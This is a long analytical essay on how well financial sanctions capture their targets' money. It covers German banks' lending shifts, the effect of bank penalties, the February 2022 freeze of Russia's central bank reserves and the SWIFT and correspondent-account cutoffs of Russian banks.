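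A war or political crisis that leads to sanctions can also reduce a country's demand for loans, so banks may have caused only part of the 38 percent fall. The gap between German and foreign offices is stronger evidence of the banks' role, because it barely changed when the researchers controlled for everything that affected a sanctioned country in a given month, including its demand for loans.

*Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, the version published by Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), reports that the foreign offices increased their lending, and that some did so even where the host country had adopted the same sanctions, if its institutions and policies against crime were weak. The working paper had found no such difference between locations when the whole UN imposed the sanctions. In *Financial sanctions*, a summary for The Conversation, the researchers put the increase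 outside the task force at 95 percent relative to German banks inside it. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 66 percent, which was a change in the offices' own positions.

Efing and colleagues also found that subsidiaries increased their lending more than branches did. A branch is legally part of the German bank, so EU sanctions bind it wherever it is, while a subsidiary is a separate company under local law and may have more freedom. This pattern suggests that legal exposure affected where the lending went.

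None of this proves that the banks broke sanctions. The Bundesbank data do not identify borrowers, and EU sanctions usually target only a few people and companies in a country. The offices abroad may have lent only to lawful customers, and the researchers suggested that banks could have moved legal business to places where the paperwork was cheaper. The 38 percent fall could also include lawful customers whom German banks dropped because checking them cost too much. Dropping them would be a side effect of the sanctions and would not raise the capture rate.

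Offices outside the task force also held small amounts, only 2.6 percent of what all the foreign offices of German banks owned in sanctioned countries at the end of 2015. In the working paper, positions across all German banks, at home and abroad, still fell by about 24 percent on average, although that estimate was only weakly significant. The shift abroad therefore seems to have offset only part of the fall within these banking groups.

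### Did large penalties stop the business or move it?

Officials had no doubt that penalties worked. When BNP settled, the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, said that the seven cases had produced "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". Vance was describing his own office's work, but the size of BNP's penalty gives his view some support. BNP's fine was set at twice its gain, so the bank had earned about $70 million from the offence. The total penalty was 128 times that gain. A bank that expected a penalty that large would lose money on such business, on average, if it had even a 1 percent chance of being caught.

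BNP had little reason to expect such a penalty before 2014. It was the first global bank to agree to plead guilty to sanctions violations on this scale, and penalties in the other six cases had averaged about $500 million. Its penalty may therefore have taught other banks something new about the risk. Losing dollar clearing could frighten a large international bank even more, since many of its ordinary customers also need dollars.

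Penalties on a bank affect the people who make its decisions less than the bank itself. The employees who bring in the business may have left by the time the bank pays ten years later. Deputy Attorney General James Cole said that BNP's failure to cooperate had significantly reduced the government's ability to charge the individuals responsible.

The later settlements fit the view that banks changed, but they are weak evidence for it. Commerzbank's conduct ended in 2008, and the conduct in Standard Chartered's second case ended in 2011, so neither case shows a large bank continuing such conduct after 2014. But the shortest delay in the table between the start of a scheme and its settlement is 11 years. If a bank had started a similar scheme in 2015 and investigators worked at the same pace, it would not settle until 2026 or later. The absence of new cases of this kind could therefore mean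 either that banks stopped or that investigators have not yet caught up.

The other possibility is that the business moved to banks with less to lose in the United States. The German study shows that location can matter a great deal, but it cannot isolate the effect of penalties. About 90 percent of the months it covers came before BNP's guilty plea, and it measures how banks reacted to sanctions, regardless of what they thought about fines. It also covers only the German banking sector and its foreign offices. If a Sudanese company left a German bank for a small foreign bank with no German parent, the data would include the German bank's withdrawal but not the company's new account.

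Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2022) come closer to following the payments themselves. They found that the banks in their sample reduced cross-border flows to newly sanctioned Russian entities, but not to zero. Some of the remaining flows were lawful, because the sanctions exempted many oil and gas payments. They also found signs that some business had moved, with Russian senders and recipients keeping their access to the financial system through a range of other countries. These findings support both views, but the study has no comparison with the years before 2014, so it cannot show whether the earlier penalties caused the reduction or the move.

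Halkbank's case shows why a less exposed bank might take the risk. Prosecutors alleged that its scheme ran until about 2016, two years after BNP's plea. Halkbank already held Iran's oil money, so the business had not moved there from BNP. But the government backing Halkbank could raise the case with the US president, and the bank ultimately paid no penalty. The senators asked the Justice Department whether foreign banks would conclude from the outcome that they could undermine sanctions as long as they pleased the president.

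The prosecution probably still hurt Halkbank, which spent more than six years under indictment. Its shares rose by as much as 8.4 percent on the day the case ended, and its chief executive said he expected better access to foreign funding.

Most plausibly, large penalties made banks that depend on dollars more careful, and some of the business moved to places with weaker enforcement. The evidence that banks became more careful is mostly indirect, and nobody has measured how much business moved because of the penalties. The United States has since put more pressure on banks that depend less on dollars, most visibly with its 2023 threat to cut off foreign banks that served Russia's war economy.

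## The Russian central bank, February 2022: a freeze over one weekend

In February 2022 the United States, the EU and their allies immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Reserves are the foreign currency, bonds and gold that a central bank can sell in a crisis to support its own currency or pay for imports. Russia's reserves had peaked at $643.2 billion on 18 February, six days before the invasion, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Has Found No Place Yet to Invest Reserves After Sanctions* (2022).

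### From the invasion to the legal ban

US officials had been coordinating sanctions with allies since November 2021, but accounts differ on how much their plans focused on the central bank. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022), officials said they had discussed the move against the bank for months. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Biden's national security team had kept the plan closely held because it feared Russian intelligence would discover it. But the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022) reported that prewar planning had concentrated on cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, and that the move against the central bank came out of 72 hours of intense diplomacy. Most likely Washington had a plan that its allies had not yet agreed to.

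Russia invaded on Thursday 24 February. Within hours Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent the US government a written proposal to sanction Russia's central bank, and that night Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, argued for the same step at an EU summit. The central bank could still trade freely. That week it intervened to support the ruble for the first time since 2014, a US official told reporters on a call published by the White House (2022).

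On Saturday 26 February the Europeans waited for US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen to finish reviewing the details, and the allies reached agreement by the evening. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022), the leaders promised to stop the central bank from using its reserves to undermine their sanctions, and to act "within the coming days". There was no legal ban yet, and on the Saturday call the US official said the government was still working out how to carry out the promise.

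The allies had therefore warned the central bank before they froze its assets, a warning Biden had ruled out giving individuals. Until the bans took effect, the central bank could lawfully order a bank to sell its bonds, exchange its euros or send its deposits to a friendlier country. It seems to have tried to do so. US officials said it had been trying since Saturday to bring assets home or move them to safe havens, and an EU official told the Financial Times of reports that Moscow had begun placing orders.

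There was no large outflow, mostly because the main Western markets were closed until Monday. Officials treated the Monday opening as their deadline, and British Treasury staff worked through the weekend to finish their measures before London opened at 7 a.m.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) contains the EU's ban and took effect on publication on Monday 28 February. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia and Imposes Sanctions* (2022) dates the EU's action to "last night", which is consistent because late Sunday in Washington was early Monday in Brussels. US officials briefed reporters at 7:04 a.m. Washington time on Monday and let them publish at 7:30, before US markets opened. The American ban took effect immediately. Canada's ban also took effect immediately that day, according to the Department of Finance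 Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022).

The EU turned the joint statement into law in a little over a day, and the United States did so in about 40 hours. Some other countries took longer. On Monday morning, US officials said they still expected the rest of the G7 to take similar action. None of these governments said how much money had left in the meantime.

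The US and the EU banned transactions with the central bank but did not technically block its reserves. OFAC put the bank on a separate list from the SDN List, as the law firm White & Case explained. Adam Smith, a sanctions lawyer quoted on the website of the think tank CNAS, said the lack of a block left Western governments an extra step away from being able to seize the money. The immediate effect on the central bank was much the same as a block, because it could not withdraw or sell anything without a transaction. OFAC still licensed certain energy-related transactions, and EU governments could authorise transactions strictly necessary for financial stability.

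### Why a few institutions could stop the money

These assets belonged to a central bank with one well-known name, so banks did not have to work out who owned them. Banks faced neither the spelling problems that let a customer through at Bank of Scotland nor the family trusts that complicated Potanin's case.

The assets also existed mainly as entries in the books of a few institutions in the sanctioning countries. The most important is Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels that holds more than €45 trillion of bonds, shares and fund units for its clients. When one client sells a bond to another, Euroclear moves the bond to the buyer's account and the cash to the seller's. It also collects the interest on each bond and the repayment at maturity, and credits both to the owner. To immobilise the reserves, Euroclear only had to stop carrying out the central bank's instructions.

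Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, put the frozen reserves in the EU and other G7 countries at about €260 billion in *Estimating the impact of sanctions on Russia's war efforts* (2025). One company, Euroclear, held €183 billion of this, or about 70 percent. A smaller amount was at Clearstream, a similar firm in Luxembourg, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025).

Most of the frozen assets began as government bonds. The issuing governments kept paying interest and repaid the bonds when they matured, but Euroclear could not pass the money on. Euroclear's balance sheet excludes the bonds it keeps for clients but includes their cash, because Euroclear owes it to them. Jones (2023) reported that the blocked payments increased the balance sheet by €99 billion in 2022, to €124 billion. By 2025, about €176 billion of the central bank's €193 billion at Euroclear had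 become cash, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' *Reparations Loan Legal Analysis* (2025).

Most of this growth came from bonds that Euroclear had already immobilised in February 2022 and that later turned into cash, so it does not show that the freeze caught more wealth every year.

Some of the cash is outside Belgium. The New Lines Institute (2025), an American think tank, found that the frozen cash was in at least eight currencies and that $104.6–125.7 billion of it appeared to be outside the EU, some of it managed by Euroclear. Keeping it frozen therefore depends partly on other governments. In *The Impending Collapse of Russia Sanctions*, the British think tank RUSI named the UK, Japan, Canada and Australia as places where Euroclear holds some of the Russian assets.

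### How much of the reserves the freeze caught

Unlike a private fortune, Russia's reserves had a published value shortly before the freeze, so a capture rate can be estimated with the $643.2 billion of 18 February as W. The value frozen, F, is less certain. Finance minister Anton Siluanov said on 13 March 2022 that Russia could not use about $300 billion, according to Interfax's *Russia denied access to $300 bln of its reserves*. A later Reuters explainer carried by the radio station WKZO gave the central bank's figure as $300–350 billion, while Axios (2022) reported nearly $400 billion in the first week.

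| Source of the estimate | Value frozen | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| FCDO | $286 billion | 44% |
| Siluanov, in Interfax | About $300 billion | 47% |
| Central bank, in WKZO | $300–350 billion | 47–54% |
| Axios | Nearly $400 billion | 62% |

The highest estimate is close to the value of all the reserves outside gold and yuan. At the start of 2022, 21.5 percent of the reserves were in gold and 17.1 percent in yuan, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*. The gold was in vaults inside Russia, and China did not join the sanctions. If the allies had frozen everything else, the freeze would have covered 61 percent of the reserves, or about $395 billion.

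Counting assets by location gives a lower figure than counting them by currency. The Bank of Russia's report on asset management (2022) shows where the issuers of its bonds and the banks holding its deposits were based in June 2021. France, Japan, Germany, the United States, Britain, Austria and Canada together accounted for 48.6 percent of the assets, or about $313 billion if the same share is applied to the February total. Another 5 percent was with international institutions and 10.7 percent was in unnamed countries. A euro deposit at a bank in a country that ignored the sanctions would count as frozen by currency but not by location.

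The best estimate is therefore a capture rate of about 47 percent, with leakage of 53 percent. Gold and yuan account for about 39 percentage points of the leakage. The other 15 points, worth about $95 billion, nearly match the share of reserves held with international institutions and unnamed countries, so a large outflow over the weekend isn't needed to explain them. The match is only rough, because the figures on where the reserves were held were eight months old and some of the unnamed countries probably joined the freeze. Several billion dollars could have left without showing up in these estimates.

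The freeze also made the reserves that weren't frozen harder to use. On the Saturday call, the US official said that "all of it", meaning the full $630 billion, would be affected, because Russia could no longer sell reserves to Western banks for rubles. That overstated the amount frozen, but gold and yuan were poor substitutes for dollars and euros in supporting the ruble. Unable to intervene as before, the central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent on Monday, and Russia imposed capital controls. The ruble still regained much of its loss by early April, and the war continued.

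### Russia's earlier move out of dollars

The central bank had prepared for such a freeze, though not well enough. US officials said on the Monday call that after the 2014 sanctions it had moved many of its dollars out of the United States but had not converted them to other currencies. This fits the bank's own figures for June 2021, when dollars made up 16.4 percent of its reserves but claims on institutions in the United States made up only 6.6 percent. Moving the dollars abroad gave them little protection, because the allies froze them too.

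In 2018 the bank also began moving reserves out of dollars and partly into yuan, according to *Russia’s foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. The dollar's share of the reserves continued to fall, from 22.2 percent in June 2020 to 10.9 percent in January 2022.

But much of the money went into other currencies that the allies could freeze. Between those two dates the euro's share rose from 29.5 to 33.9 percent, while the combined share of gold and yuan, which were beyond the allies' reach, rose only from 35.1 to 38.6 percent. The bank had halved its dollar share, but this protected it only if the United States acted without Europe.

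Giving up the sanctioning countries' currencies completely would have been difficult, because few countries issue currencies that a central bank can trade quickly in large amounts, and most of those countries joined the sanctions. Governor Elvira Nabiullina said in a statement published in April (Bank of Russia, 2022) that the bank had built one cushion for a financial crisis and another for a geopolitical crisis. A financial crisis calls for dollars and euros, which Western governments can freeze.

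How to classify the gold and yuan depends on when the threat of a freeze became credible. If that was in February 2022, they were never within reach. If it was in 2014, when sanctions gave Russia eight years' notice, some of them count as value that Russia moved before the freeze.

### How long the freeze can last and what it costs

Governments can also lose hold of frozen money years later if they let the freeze lapse. EU member states must renew sanctions unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended this freeze. RUSI was particularly concerned about Hungary and Slovakia. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that about €210 billion of the reserves were frozen in Europe. If Russia had recovered all of that, the capture rate would have fallen from 47 percent to about 9 percent.

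In December 2025 the EU removed this risk, at least for now. It adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) by majority vote. This emergency economic measure prohibits transferring the reserves. They stay immobilised even if the sanctions lapse, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained. The ban needs no periodic renewal and can last as long as the economic risks from the war persist. The Bank of Russia has asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

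So far, holding the assets has earned far more than it has cost. Euroclear received €17.1 billion in interest on them from 2022 to 2025, based on the annual figures in Interfax (2026). It received another €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026). In those nine months it had direct costs of €233 million, including €162 million for claims in Russian courts, and lost another €27 million of business income. About €8 billion of the proceeds from the assets has gone to support Ukraine.

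The legal claims are much larger than these costs. A Moscow court ruled for the central bank in May 2026 in a case over about €200 billion, and another court rejected Euroclear's appeal in July. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) states that the company does not recognise the Russian courts' jurisdiction. The rating agency Fitch considers the legal and liquidity risks remote over the next 12 to 18 months.

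Taking the assets would be riskier for Euroclear than holding them. In 2025 the European Commission proposed using up to €165 billion of them to finance Ukraine, but EU leaders chose to borrow €90 billion jointly, as Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls* reported. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November 2026 that no amount of capital would let it survive a unilateral confiscation or forced transfer, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). She said Euroclear's shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to help first. Urbain has an obvious interest in leaving the assets where they are, but the figures support her warning. In June 2026 Euroclear had about €9.2 billion of core capital and held €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets. If the EU took the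 assets and Euroclear still owed the money to their owners, the shortfall would be about 22 times its capital.

Sanctioned Russian assets at Euroclear had reached €204 billion by the end of September, out of a balance sheet of €244 billion. RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026) takes these figures from Euroclear's report and notes that the company does not separate the central bank's assets from those of other sanctioned Russians. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) explains that the total also grows because Euroclear adds part of the income to the blocked accounts. Using the €204 billion to calculate the capture rate for February 2022 would therefore be wrong.

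### Is this case too easy?

A fair objection is that almost everything favoured the allies. The target could not hide its identity and had published the make-up of its reserves, most of what the allies froze was with one company, and the main markets were closed for the weekend. An owner whose assets trade at weekends would have had more than a day to move them after the joint statement. MidFirst's two customers made their large payments within about five hours of their designation.

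The objection is largely right about speed. The four days from invasion to freeze are a reasonable guide to how fast governments can act against another central bank with reserves in the West, if they have already agreed on a plan. The United States froze the Afghan central bank's reserves after the Taliban took power in August 2021 (Fortune, 2022). Finding a private person's companies and trusts is a different problem, and the four days are little help in estimating how long that takes.

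Even in this easy case, with a known owner and cooperative custodians, the allies failed to freeze about half of the reserves, because Russia kept them as gold at home or in places where the freeze did not apply. Faster action by banks would not have reached the gold. A freeze could catch more than 47 percent of another target's assets, and could catch all of them if the target kept everything in London and New York. A target's choices years before a freeze can therefore matter more than the speed of the freeze.

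The next freeze of this kind may be harder to carry out and measure. In March 2022 the Bank of Russia stopped publishing reports on the structure of its reserves to limit sanctions risks, according to Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022).

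## Russian banks, 2022: SWIFT disconnection and correspondent-account cutoffs

Some of Russia's largest commercial banks had up to a month before sanctions took effect, while the Russian central bank had one weekend between the allies' public warning and the ban on its transactions. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced sanctions on Sberbank and VTB, which together held more than half of the assets in Russia's banking system. It blocked VTB immediately but gave American banks 30 days to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts. The EU then ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks within ten days, including VTB but not Sberbank.

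| Measure (2022) | Announcement | Legal effect | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US blocking of VTB, Otkritie, Sovcombank and Novikombank | 24 February | Immediate | Balances at US banks froze; firms could finish dealings with all but Novikombank until 26 March |
| US order to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts | 24 February | 26 March | Sberbank could keep using its dollar accounts for up to 30 days |
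| UK licence to wind down dealings with VTB | 25 February | 25 February to 27 March | Firms could close out their existing positions with VTB |
| EU ban on SWIFT services for seven banks | 26 February in outline, 2 March in law | 12 March | SWIFT disconnected them on 12 March, but their euro payments had almost stopped before then |
| EU ban on SWIFT services for Sberbank and two other banks | 3 June | 14 June | SWIFT disconnected them on 14 June |

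### What the banks could do before the deadlines

VTB's balances at American banks froze on the first day, but OFAC's *General License No. 11* (2022) gave people who had dealings with VTB 30 days to complete whatever was "ordinarily incident and necessary" to winding them down. The licence also covered Otkritie and Sovcombank. During the same month, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2022) let American banks reject other payments involving the three banks instead of blocking them. A foreign company that had just sent dollars to a supplier with an account at VTB could therefore get them back. VTB could also get back dollars it sent through New York from an account in another country, so the second licence reduced the amount frozen.

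In Britain, HM Treasury's *General Licence* (2022) was also meant for VTB's counterparties. It allowed anyone except VTB and its subsidiaries to wind down a transaction with the bank. VTB could take the steps needed to complete it, but the licence did not allow VTB to wind down positions on its own initiative.

OFAC's *Directive 2 under Executive Order 14024* required American banks to close Sberbank's accounts and stop processing its transactions from 12:01 a.m. on 26 March. Until then, Sberbank could send and receive dollars and withdraw what it held. A bank normally pays out the balance when it closes an account, so the order, by design, would have frozen none of Sberbank's money even if every American bank had fully complied. There seems to be no public figure for how much Sberbank moved during the 30 days before the deadline.

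Thirty days became a fairly standard wind-down period. OFAC's *Is there a wind-down period for transactions involving the Russian financial institutions* lists 30 days for the state development bank VEB. Britain allowed 30 days for its own ban on correspondent banking, although OFSI's *General licence* (2022) extended the deadline for some dealings to 24 June. The United States fully blocked Sberbank in April, then gave firms until 12 July to wind down dealings with the bank's Kazakh and European subsidiaries, as Willkie's *OFAC issues new Russia-related general license* (2022) reported.

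### Why governments allowed the delays

The Treasury said its licences were meant to keep the impact on the intended targets and reduce harm to third parties. Energy was the largest concern. The Treasury licensed energy payments separately because high prices were already hurting ordinary people, and it said the sanctions would not prevent banks from processing those payments.

The EU left Sberbank and Gazprombank on SWIFT because they handled most of the payments for Russian oil and gas, according to Stamegna and Boehm (2022), in *Russia's war on Ukraine*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. It gave SWIFT and other operators ten days to carry out the cutoff because they needed a short transition to limit the damage to European businesses and financial markets, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a European Commission press release.

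Some of the delay came before the ten days began. The National (2022) reported that on 26 February the allies said they would remove "certain" Russian banks from SWIFT, but SWIFT could not act on a political statement. It was still waiting for legal instructions on 1 March, according to Interfax's *SWIFT to disconnect individual Russian banks after receiving legal instructions*. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) provided them the next day.

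SWIFT then had to identify the network addresses of the listed companies. According to its *Ukraine and Russia Geopolitical Issues and Sanctions Customer FAQs* (2022), it identified seven banks and seven of their Russian subsidiaries on 2 March and confirmed the 16 address codes they used on 4 March. It warned its members, notified the banks concerned and scheduled the disconnection for between 10:00 and 23:00 GMT on Saturday 12 March. Any message still in the queue at disconnection would be permanently lost, so customers needed some notice to avoid losing track of their payments.

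SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks faster than this in 2012. On 15 March, it announced that it would cut off those under EU sanctions at 16:00 GMT on 17 March (Swift 2012). The Russian banks had more trade with Europe to wind up, which probably explains most of the difference. The EU imported €164 billion of goods from Russia in 2021. According to Swift, many of the Iranian banks returned in January 2016 after the EU took them off its list, and in November 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, citing the stability of the global financial system rather than an EU order.

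### One dollar payment, with and without SWIFT

Suppose a Russian importer with an account at Sberbank owes $100,000 to a machine maker in Turkey. Sberbank takes the money from the importer's account and sends a SWIFT message to the New York bank where it keeps a dollar account. The New York bank checks the message against the sanctions lists, subtracts $100,000 from Sberbank's account and adds it to the account of the machine maker's bank. That bank then credits the machine maker.

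If Sberbank loses only SWIFT, its dollars are still in New York and the bank holding them may still pay them out, but Sberbank has to send its instructions another way. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) confirmed that European firms could legally use paper, fax or email to continue permitted trade with a disconnected bank, as long as the bank was not under an asset freeze. Staff at the receiving bank then have to verify each instruction and enter the details by hand, which some banks will refuse to do.

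If Sberbank loses the correspondent account instead, its message can still reach New York in seconds, but the payment fails because there is no account to debit. Using another bank's account would not work either, since the US directive covers any transaction involving Sberbank and the New York bank has to reject the payment. If the importer banked with VTB, the New York bank would have to freeze the $100,000, at least once the licence allowing it to reject such payments had expired.

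The American order also covered more of the Sberbank group than the EU's SWIFT ban did. It applied to foreign financial companies in which Sberbank owned at least 50 percent, and it named 25 subsidiaries across Russia and six other countries. The EU ban covered foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated outside Russia.

In 2022, Sberbank stayed on SWIFT for 80 days after American banks had to close its accounts. The EU froze VTB's funds on 8 April, 27 days after the bank was cut off from SWIFT. During those 27 days, European banks could lawfully have processed some of VTB's payments by fax.

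The SWIFT ban added little to the existing limits on dollar transactions by the first seven banks because, as Davis Polk noted, the United States and Britain had already blocked all of them. A senior Russian banker told Reuters, in remarks reprinted by Firstpost, that cutting off banks already under sanctions "doesn't really make a difference", although he thought a ban on the top 30 banks would.

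### Euro payments stopped before SWIFT did

The best data on payments seem to contradict this. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, found that exclusion from SWIFT had a larger effect than any other EU sanction, including an asset freeze. TARGET2 was the eurozone central banks' system for large payments, and it settled about 350,000 of them a day. The researchers followed the daily payments of each Russian bank code from January 2021 to March 2023 and compared banks under EU sanctions with other Russian banks. In simplified form, their model is:

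Payments = exp(β × Sanction + bank effect + day effect)

The bank and day effects are controls like those in the study of German banks. A sanction multiplies payments by e^β. For an asset freeze, β was about −4.9, a fall of about 99.2 percent. For exclusion from SWIFT, β was −10.0 for incoming payments and −8.8 for outgoing ones, a fall of more than 99.9 percent in each case. An EU ban on lending to a bank or trading its securities was associated with a fall of almost 90 percent, even though it did not prohibit payments.

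The banks' payments fell by about 99 percent between the official announcement and the disconnection, while SWIFT was still carrying messages normally. This timing suggests that something other than the loss of the network stopped the payments. Banks on one side or both must have stopped the payments themselves, perhaps because they expected trouble or because the United States and Britain had already blocked the same seven banks. The model includes only EU sanctions, so some of the effect it attributes to SWIFT may be due to the American and British blocks.

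The ranking is also sensitive to the unit of analysis. When Drott and colleagues looked at pairs of banks instead of single banks, a freeze reduced outgoing payments by 99.6 percent and exclusion from SWIFT reduced them by 99.5 percent.

The announcement of the SWIFT ban may still have had a large effect. A European bank about to lose its normal means of contact with VTB has good reason to end the relationship, partly because taking VTB's orders another way, such as by fax, might raise questions from regulators. Losing SWIFT may therefore do more damage than the dollar example implies, because other banks can choose whether to keep dealing with a disconnected bank, and they tend to be cautious.

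The sanctioned banks don't seem to have rushed their euros out through TARGET2 in the ten days before disconnection, since their outgoing payments fell as sharply as their incoming ones. They could have moved money earlier or by other routes. The Bundesbank's *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023) notes that the data exclude other payment systems and cannot rule out evasion. There is little sign within TARGET2 that other Russian banks took over the business, since their payments after the invasion did not differ reliably from those of banks in most of the neighbouring countries examined.

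### The run on deposits

Russian savers reacted even faster than European banks. Households' money at Russian banks fell by 1.2 trillion rubles, or 3.5 percent, in February, mostly in the last week, according to central bank figures carried by the state news agency TASS (2022). BOFIT's *Timely CBR support measures avert banking sector panic* (2022) called it a record monthly fall. The central bank had to lend heavily to keep the banks supplied with cash. Governor Elvira Nabiullina said its support peaked at ten trillion rubles (TASS, *Russian banking system operating smoothly, says Central Bank Governor*).

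The worst of the run was over before the main cutoffs took effect. By mid-March, banks had repaid most of the extra money they had borrowed from the central bank, according to the Bank of Russia's *Banking Sector Liquidity and Financial Markets* (2022). SWIFT had disconnected the seven banks only days before, and American banks had until 26 March to close Sberbank's accounts. Stamegna and Boehm reported that by 4 March the European Central Bank had already judged Sberbank's European arm likely to fail and ordered it to close.

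Foreign-currency accounts took longer to stabilise. Customers withdrew about $9.8 billion from them in March, and the outflow ended only in early April, according to the Bank of Russia's *Situation with household funds held at banks stabilises in March* (2022). The central bank blamed the shortage of foreign currency on the blocking of its own accounts and those of Russian banks on the SDN List, a ban on importing banknotes, and household demand. It did not mention SWIFT among its examples.

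High interest rates and limits on taking foreign currency out of the country helped ruble savings recover quickly. In April, households put 1.3 trillion rubles back into ruble deposits, almost as much as they had withdrawn in the previous two months, according to the Bank of Russia's *April sees household funds return to banks almost in full* (2022).

Nobody can separate the effect of the bank sanctions on this run from the effects of the war and the freeze of the central bank's reserves, because all three happened within five days. The figures do show that a delay of 10 or 30 days before the sanctions took effect did not postpone the damage, because depositors acted on the news.

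### The banks that stayed connected

Sberbank's energy exception lasted until June, when the EU removed the bank from SWIFT along with Rosselkhozbank, the state agricultural bank, and Credit Bank of Moscow. Swift (2022) confirmed that it disconnected them on 14 June, 11 days after the EU published the regulation. The EU froze Sberbank's funds only on 21 July, almost five months after the invasion. Gazprombank was still connected in March 2023, when ten Russian banks were off the network.

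The EU added 13 more banks to the messaging ban in February 2025. In July 2025 it replaced that ban with a ban on all transactions and extended it to 45 banks. The change suggests that European officials had come to see the messaging ban as too weak, since a transaction ban also covers payments arranged by fax.

Many small Russian banks stayed connected to SWIFT. Free Russia Foundation's *The evolution of the US–Russia sanctions regime* counted about 200 Russian banks still on the network in mid-2025 and said they helped others evade sanctions. The foundation is an advocacy group that wants every Russian bank disconnected. A small bank with a SWIFT connection may mostly serve lawful trade, so the count indicates how many banks could be used for evasion, not how much evasion took place.

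Russia has its own messaging network, SPFS, which its central bank launched in 2014. According to Stamegna and Boehm, SPFS had around 400 users in 2022 and operated within Russia, while SWIFT linked more than 11,000 banks and carried about 42 million messages a day in 2021. In March 2022, Iran's ambassador in Moscow said that Iran was trying to connect its banks to SPFS. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), launched in 2015, could be more useful to Russia because it handles payments in yuan as well as messages.

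Neither SPFS nor CIPS can replace a dollar account in New York. In the example of the Turkish machine maker, SPFS could at best replace the SWIFT message, and only if the bank at the other end used it too. CIPS could help if the seller accepted yuan. The willingness of banks in other countries to provide such routes depends more on their fear of American penalties than on the software.

### How Russian banks prepared between 2014 and 2019

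The 30 days that Sberbank received in 2022 followed eight years of warning. *"Crime and Punishment"?* (2023), a working paper by Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena published by the Prague economics institute CERGE-EI, studies how Russian banks responded to earlier warnings during the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea. Western governments sanctioned politically connected banks in stages, covering 44 financial institutions in 12 announcements between 2014 and 2019, beginning with Bank Rossiya in March 2014.

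This staggered timing let the researchers see how banks behaved when they had reason to expect sanctions but were not yet under them. Using monthly balance sheets, they matched 36 targeted banks with similar Russian banks that had no recognised political connections and never came under sanctions. They measured how the two groups diverged after the first announcement, and separately how each targeted bank changed once it was sanctioned itself. Comparing each bank only before and after its own sanctions would have missed anything it did in advance.

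Twenty of the 36 banks eventually came under blocking sanctions. In the two years after the first announcement, before they were blocked themselves, these banks cut their foreign assets by 2.4 percent of their total assets relative to the comparison group. As a group they held 12 percent of their assets abroad in January 2014, so they seem to have moved roughly a fifth of their foreign assets before sanctions could freeze them. The other 16, mostly large state banks and their subsidiaries, later faced restrictions only on new borrowing. They reduced their foreign assets by a similar 2.3 percent of total assets, but they also borrowed more abroad before the restrictions applied to them.

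The large state banks did not keep selling foreign assets when their own sanctions were announced, presumably because they had already adjusted. The banks under blocking sanctions even rebuilt some of their foreign holdings relative to the comparison group, by up to 2.3 percent of total assets. Mamonov and colleagues suggest that these banks had been too pessimistic and sold too much.

Russian National Commercial Bank, in Crimea, had 17 percent of its assets abroad when the United States sanctioned Bank Rossiya. Within two months the share had fallen to 2 percent. The bank had little left abroad to freeze when the EU froze its funds on 30 July 2014.

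The balance sheets do not show which countries the assets were in, so a bank that sold bonds in Frankfurt looks the same as one that withdrew a loan in Kazakhstan. Private banks with political connections may also have prepared for sanctions. When the researchers counted those most likely to have done so as targets, the estimated effects of the first announcement shrank by 46 percent on average but remained statistically significant. The researchers concluded that sanctioning all the banks at once could have done far more damage, which is plausible, but no government tried it.

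### Should governments give a grace period?

A wind-down period before a cutoff can protect companies that have done nothing wrong. If banks block everything on the first day, a company that has already shipped goods to a customer of VTB may have to apply for a licence to be paid. A sudden cutoff can also leave banks unsure which payments have settled, and it is hard to carry out accurately when each target has several subsidiaries and address codes. It can be politically difficult too, since European governments that relied on Russian gas might have rejected the SWIFT ban altogether if it had interrupted energy payments in the first week.

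The argument against delaying a cutoff is that announcing it in advance also warns the target. After 2014, Russian banks sold foreign assets when sanctions on other banks only hinted that they might be next, and in 2022 Sberbank knew the exact date and time of its cutoff. The delay also let the Russian central bank deal with the run on deposits before the closing of dollar accounts. Had both happened in the last week of February, the banks would have been harder to support.

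A grace period may also help innocent counterparties less than governments intend, because a licence permits a bank to process a payment but does not require it to. The seven banks' euro payments had almost stopped before the SWIFT ban took effect, so many firms with lawful payments to finish probably found that no bank would handle them.

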